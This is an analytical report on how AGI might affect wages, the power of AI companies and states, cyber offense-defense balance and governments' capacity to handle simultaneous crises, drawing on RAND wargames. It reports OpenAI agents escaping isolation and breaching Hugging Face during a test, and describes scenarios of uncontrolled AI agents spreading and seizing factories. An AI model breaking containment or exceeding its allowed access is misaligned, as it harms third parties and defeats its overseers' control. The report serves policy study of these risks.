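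Wages may be a better indicator of automation's effects, since they collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was steepest among the lowest earners. The result needs confirmation, because Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs.

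None of this shows that AGI's effects would be as mild. Today's systems leave a lot of work to people, and in the model wages hold up until machines can do most tasks, so the labor market of 2026 would look about as calm at the start of the baseline AGI scenario as in business as usual. Firms have also adjusted slowly so far because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as fast as its people leave. If AGI could replace experienced staff, firms could lay them off within months.

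The earliest warning might be that workers' share of income falls while wages are still rising, as happens between 60% and 70% automation in the example. That share also changes for other reasons, such as shifts in profits or in the mix of industries. A rise in layoffs of experienced workers in jobs exposed to automation would be a more specific sign, and it could show up quickly in monthly payroll data.

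### AI companies and the state

Most firms would buy AGI from the few that build it. Those few also choose when to release it and to whom, and their choices can matter as much as a government's. For example, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, it chose which companies could first use the model to search their software for flaws.

In June 2026, the American government showed that it could overrule such a company when its export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But officials acted on a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found, so the government depended on one company for information about another's product, and the order ended in a bargain with Anthropic.

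States had much less authority over open models. The US government could not give the Chinese company Zhipu a comparable order before it published the weights of GLM-5.3, and nobody could recall the model afterwards.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. No Chinese company signed it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still be useful, because officials need to know what a model can do before they can decide whether to restrict it. But a company that disliked the auditor's findings could leave the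 accord without breaking the law.

The June order was therefore a stronger demonstration of state power than the September accord. Governments can stop a company in their territory from selling a closed model if they learn of a danger in time. They have less control over how the company uses the model internally, and Forethought's warnings about AI-enabled coups concern this internal use.

### Would wide access weaken large firms?

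An AI company's power to choose its customers depends on their having no good alternative. If a good open-weight model were available, a firm that Anthropic turned away could run it instead, and no developer could charge much more than the cost of the chips. Pavel and colleagues accept that wide access can lead to innovation and competition. A five-person firm with AGI might offer services that used to require hundreds of employees, and take business from the large insurer in the earlier example.

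Some early signs fit this view. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Americans have been applying to start businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. But not every application leads to a successful company, and the rise may have little to do with AI. They also cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to have smaller, more technical and more senior teams than other start-ups. Such firms could challenge large companies without hiring the young people those companies no longer want.

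Small firms would still need chips, customers and money. Korinek and Suh find that computing power could earn very high returns at first and become an ordinary kind of capital only once people had built enough of it, which might take a long time. During that period, wide access to models could move power from the companies that train them to those that own data centres, though some companies do both.

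More competition also makes the automation problem worse. If thousands of small firms can undercut the insurer, it has even less freedom to keep its staff or retrain them slowly. A monopoly could automate gradually, although it might instead keep the savings. Wide access could therefore reduce the power of individual companies but lead companies in general to replace workers faster.

Economists could find out which effect is larger by studying industries before and after a capable open model appears. If small firms were gaining, new entrants would win a larger share of sales, prices would fall relative to costs, and more start-ups would survive their first few years. If large firms were gaining, their profit margins and share of sales would rise even though everyone had the same model. Researchers would also need payroll data on very small firms, which ADP's sample mostly lacks, to see whether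 new companies hire the workers that older ones shed. They could use records of who owns and rents AI chips to see whether the new firms depended on a few data-centre owners.

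## Whether governments could cope with several disruptions at once

"The Wild Frontier" describes how several disruptions may hit states at once and exhaust their resources. This could happen if AGI helps attackers more than defenders, making every kind of trouble harder to contain. It could happen even if defenders do well against each threat, because the same officials, engineers and budgets have to deal with all of them.

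### How more effort on both sides can favour defence

The balance between attackers and defenders may change even if both get much better at what they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why with the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is worth little because the enemy can go round it, so a whole wall is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line had this weakness in 1940. France hadn't extended it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan took advantage of the gap.

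Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground invasions and in hacking. As both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. Their hacking example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random, the attacker can expect to hold

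A × (N − D) ÷ N

zero-days. The table uses a program with 100 flaws and gives both sides the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that hunting for flaws therefore did defenders little good, and the top of the table supports his argument. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, the defender has missed so few that extra effort by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws.

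The calculation assumes that the two searches are unrelated, that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. That could matter a good deal under parity of access, since people who run the same model will probably find many of the same flaws.

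But wide access also increases the number of attackers. If the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds ten at random will, on average, have one zero-day, a flaw the defender missed. Ten such attackers working independently would together find six or seven of the ten missed flaws. They would find fewer if they all used the same model in the same way.

Defenders also have to be very thorough to keep users safe. An attacker who needs only one zero-day is hardly worse off with nine than with 25. Fixing so many bugs with help from Claude Mythos Preview may have moved Firefox a long way down the table, but nobody knows how many are left. Programmers also keep adding flaws, and AI lets them write more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run only if they found most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

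### Where defence may not catch up

A flaw stays dangerous until every hospital and water company that uses the program has installed a fix, but the calculation counts it as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If the defender and an attacker both find all 100 flaws, and a third of the fixes never reach a particular hospital, the attacker can still use about 33 flaws there. Better searching by the defender can't reduce that number, and it may even help attackers, who can study a published fix to work out what it repairs.

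Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research, but under their general argument, defence eventually wins if a defender can stop the attack at any point it covers fully and has the resources to cover every point. Defence against pathogens may not meet either condition. Vaccines seldom protect everyone who gets them, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next. A single gap can also be enough for an attack to succeed, because a disease spreads from the first people infected to everyone else. Masks and DNA screening work against many pathogens, which brings defence closer to covering every point, but neither works perfectly.

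Physical infrastructure poses a different problem because its protection is hard to copy. A software fix can protect a million computers for almost the same cost as one, whereas a guard or a spare transformer protects one substation. Garfinkel and Dafoe's closest example is missile defence, where they expect the attacker to keep gaining as both sides add missiles and interceptors. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. That is four missiles out of 100, or 40 out of 1,000, even though the defender fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders would do better against swarms of drones. Defending drones can hover around a target and attack several enemies in turn.

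An attacker can also choose the kinds of targets the defender has neglected. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an AI agent played China against an American side trying to protect a broad range of military systems. The agent first targeted military contractors, then moved to undefended logistics software, where it could corrupt the information planners use to schedule cargo. A government that has nearly eliminated zero-days in its own software may therefore only divert attackers to other targets.

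### The Hugging Face breach and careless developers

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI, whose agents broke in during a test, is one of the world's leading AI developers and had every reason to avoid such an accident, but it tried to isolate the agents and failed. It didn't discover that its agents were probably responsible until a few days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On the other hand, Hugging Face reportedly used an open-weight model in its defence. A company that could use only closed models would have depended on a developer's permission, and safeguards against hacking might have stopped those models from examining the attackers' code. The breach didn't bring down anything essential, but the agents weren't trying to.

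The breach supports RAND's warning that safety standards weaken as developers multiply. If a well-funded developer can lose control of its agents during a test, a hundred smaller ones with less money and fewer safety staff would probably do so more often. If each developer caused such an accident once every 20 years, five developers would cause one every four years, and a hundred would cause five a year. If the 95 newcomers had accidents twice as often, the total would be almost ten a year.

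The damage from each accident may grow as well. A RAND paper on building AI into the economy and government quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who blamed many disasters on complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A hospital that lets AI agents order its drugs, schedule its staff and pay its suppliers may run better on most days, but a fault in one agent could quickly spread to all of them.

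Accidents affect a government's ability to cope because the same people have to respond to both accidents and attacks. At first, nobody may know whether an event was an accident or an attack.

### Why the last few incidents do the most harm

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple picture of what happens when incidents pile up. Imagine one national response team that deals with incidents one at a time. They arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. Let ρ be the share of the team's time that incidents take up. In the standard version of this problem, the average wait before the team starts on an incident, measured in average handling times, is

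ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

If a team is busy 50% of the time, a new incident waits, on average, as long as the team takes to handle one incident. At 90%, it waits nine times as long. For a team that needs two days per incident, an 80% rise in incidents, from a load of 50% to 90%, would therefore lengthen the average wait from two days to 18. At 100%, the backlog grows without limit. These figures are only an illustration, since real governments have many teams, can call in help, and deal with the most urgent cases first.

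The formula still shows how a government could cope well with hacking, and then with hacking and an epidemic, but fall badly behind when a third, smaller problem arrives, because by then it has hardly any spare time. A list of separate dangers would hide this risk, and the government's past record would give little warning of it.

One disruption can also slow the response to another. At 80% load, the team's average wait is eight days. If a cyberattack on the telephone network then makes every incident take 20% longer to handle, the load rises to 96% and the average wait to about 58 days, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. According to The Sociable, RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2024) describes a scenario in which attackers cause this kind of disruption deliberately. To keep the United States out of a war overseas, they attack power grids, water plants, transport and Wall Street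 at home, and damage to one system spreads to others.

Specialized agencies reduce this problem, since the officials who pay unemployment benefits don't also track viruses. But every crisis draws on some of the same limited resources: the president's time, the country's security engineers, electricity and money. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games with officials, business people and others from the United States, Europe and Asia. Players pointed out that mass automation would reduce income tax revenue just as more people needed support. The government would then have less to spend on hospitals and power grids, even before any attack on them.

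### What RAND's crisis exercises found

RAND has also put officials and analysts in imaginary crises to see what they would want to do. In a typical Day After AGI exercise, which lasts two hours, 10 to 16 people play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Experts brief them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss what to recommend. They then hear how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse.

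Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs of a game, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which are now spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories.

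The players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and would have moved forces to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted to form a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was uncontrolled AI, they thought they would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

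Wide access would make attacks even harder to attribute. Investigators have a short list of suspects when only a few governments can carry out an attack, but if thousands of groups have the same model, investigators can learn little from an attack's methods about who carried it out.

The players also didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, or whether the government could shut down the dangerous systems without shutting down everything. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a way to communicate if attackers had compromised the telephone networks. They worried that China or another state would take advantage of the confusion, and asked for ways to deter this. Guarding against a second crisis would have used some of the resources they needed for the first.

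In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that can find and repair flaws in software. As the system repairs Chinese networks, American spies start losing access to them. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and others hit Taiwan just before a typhoon. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on the six sessions held in 2025, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. They were willing to do this without good intelligence on the system and without knowing whether the Chinese government, an AI beyond its control or somebody else had launched the attacks. Acting aggressively on such weak evidence could start a war on top of the other disruptions.

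### Consulting allies in time

Players of Cyber Surprise wanted plans for coordinating with allies to be in place before a crisis, and players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency said much the same. They doubted that anyone could set up new diplomatic channels quickly enough once an attack had begun. They also wanted a private line to China for dealing with uncontrolled AI. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could partly serve that purpose.

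European officials had similar difficulties. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals launch large-scale cyberattacks using a model that the players' own government has backed. At first the government can put pressure on the developer, but then an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appears. Players lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis. National agencies had no prior assessment of which systems were most exposed, so the players couldn't decide which to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

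Coordination can also fail within a single country. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) describes a NATO exercise that combined cyberattacks, physical disruption and false information. One observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Teams in different countries also struggled to act together across time zones. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven American games about foreign propaganda and unrest over AI, in which state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with the federal government.

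These exercises are better evidence of what officials lack than of whether governments would fail. The designers chose severe crises, and RAND's players had two hours and no departments to do detailed work for them. Smith and colleagues set out to collect the questions, tools and plans that players wanted, not to estimate how much disruption a country could withstand.

Most of the exercises also follow a single crisis as it gets worse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the "Wild Frontier" problem. In its scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The exercise was run in ten sessions with 119 participants, who most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against an accident or an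 attack.

### What governments have on their side

Governments would have AGI too, and far more computing power than a criminal gang. Some have begun to use today's AI for defence. After an exercise with technology companies in April 2026, the US Army planned to field and test "two potential units" of AI tools that can act on their own, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

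Queueing theory supports this reply as strongly as it supports the worry. If AGI halved the two days the imaginary response team needs per incident, the team's load would fall from 90% to 45%, and the average wait would drop from 18 days to less than one. But if AGI also doubled the number of incidents, the load would return to 90% and the wait would be nine days. The result depends on whether AGI reduces the time the team spends on each incident faster than it increases the number of incidents.

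AGI would probably save the most time on analysis. It could read through a stolen hard drive or compare a thousand attacks in minutes, which might ease the attribution problem that delayed RAND's players. It would save less time on replacing a burnt-out transformer or getting ministers to agree. A government with plenty of chips but too few electricians could still fall behind after an attack on its power grid. Smith and colleagues' players also noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might have to ask those companies for help during a crisis.

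How governments have handled past crises is also somewhat encouraging. In 2020 the United States went through a pandemic, unemployment of almost 15%, a record number of Atlantic storms, nationwide protests and the discovery that foreign spies had got into many government networks. Hundreds of thousands of people died and the government borrowed enormous sums, but it kept functioning. Ukraine, with a lot of foreign help, kept its trains and banks running for years despite invasion, missile strikes on its power stations and constant cyberattacks.

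Both cases differ from "The Wild Frontier". An intelligent attacker, unlike a storm, might wait until rescue workers are busy elsewhere. Ukraine's allies were at peace and had money and equipment to spare. If AGI caused trouble everywhere in the same year, each country would have less to offer the others. Past cyberattacks may also be a poor guide. Sulmeyer (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected. One reason is a shortage of expert attackers, which AI eases.

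The rate at which people die in wars has shown no clear trend over the centuries despite huge changes in weapons, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure how easy it is to attack. Nuclear weapons, for example, make it very easy to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept anyone from doing so since 1945. That fear would do little to restrain a group that investigators can't identify.

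Rich states therefore seem unlikely to collapse from cyberattacks and job losses alone, because they could respond with money, repairs and better software. They seem much less secure if a pandemic or a war comes at the same time. Poorer states have fewer resources to spare and might be overwhelmed by disruptions that a richer state would survive.

### Signs that defence is falling behind

Researchers could estimate how close defenders are to finding every flaw by having two teams search the same program separately. If one team found 60 flaws and the other found 50, with 30 in common, the second team would have found half of the first team's flaws. It would probably also have found about half of all the flaws, so the total would be about 100. Repeating the test every year would show whether defenders were finding a growing share. The teams should use different models, because two copies of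 one model would miss the same flaws and make the defence look better than it was.

Governments should also compare how long hospitals and utilities take to install a fix with how long attackers take to start using the flaw, because finding flaws isn't enough if fixes arrive late. Defence would be weakening relative to attack if the time attackers take fell faster than the time needed to install fixes.

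The most useful measure of the overall response might be how long victims wait for help. If incidents rose by a tenth and waiting times doubled, response teams would be close to their limit, even if they had dealt with every case so far. Another bad sign would be a backlog that no longer cleared between waves of attacks. Officials could also track how many serious attacks they attributed before they had to choose a response, and how many apparent attacks turned out to be accidents. If accidents rose in step with the number of developers, that would support RAND's warning about safety standards.

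RAND could test the claim about simultaneous crises by assigning one crisis to some groups of players and three to similar groups, giving every group the same staff and budget. If the groups with three crises took about three times as long to reach sound decisions, governments could prepare by adding people and money in proportion. If they took ten times as long, or assigned the same engineers to two places at once, the combination would pose a danger that separate plans for each crisis would not address.
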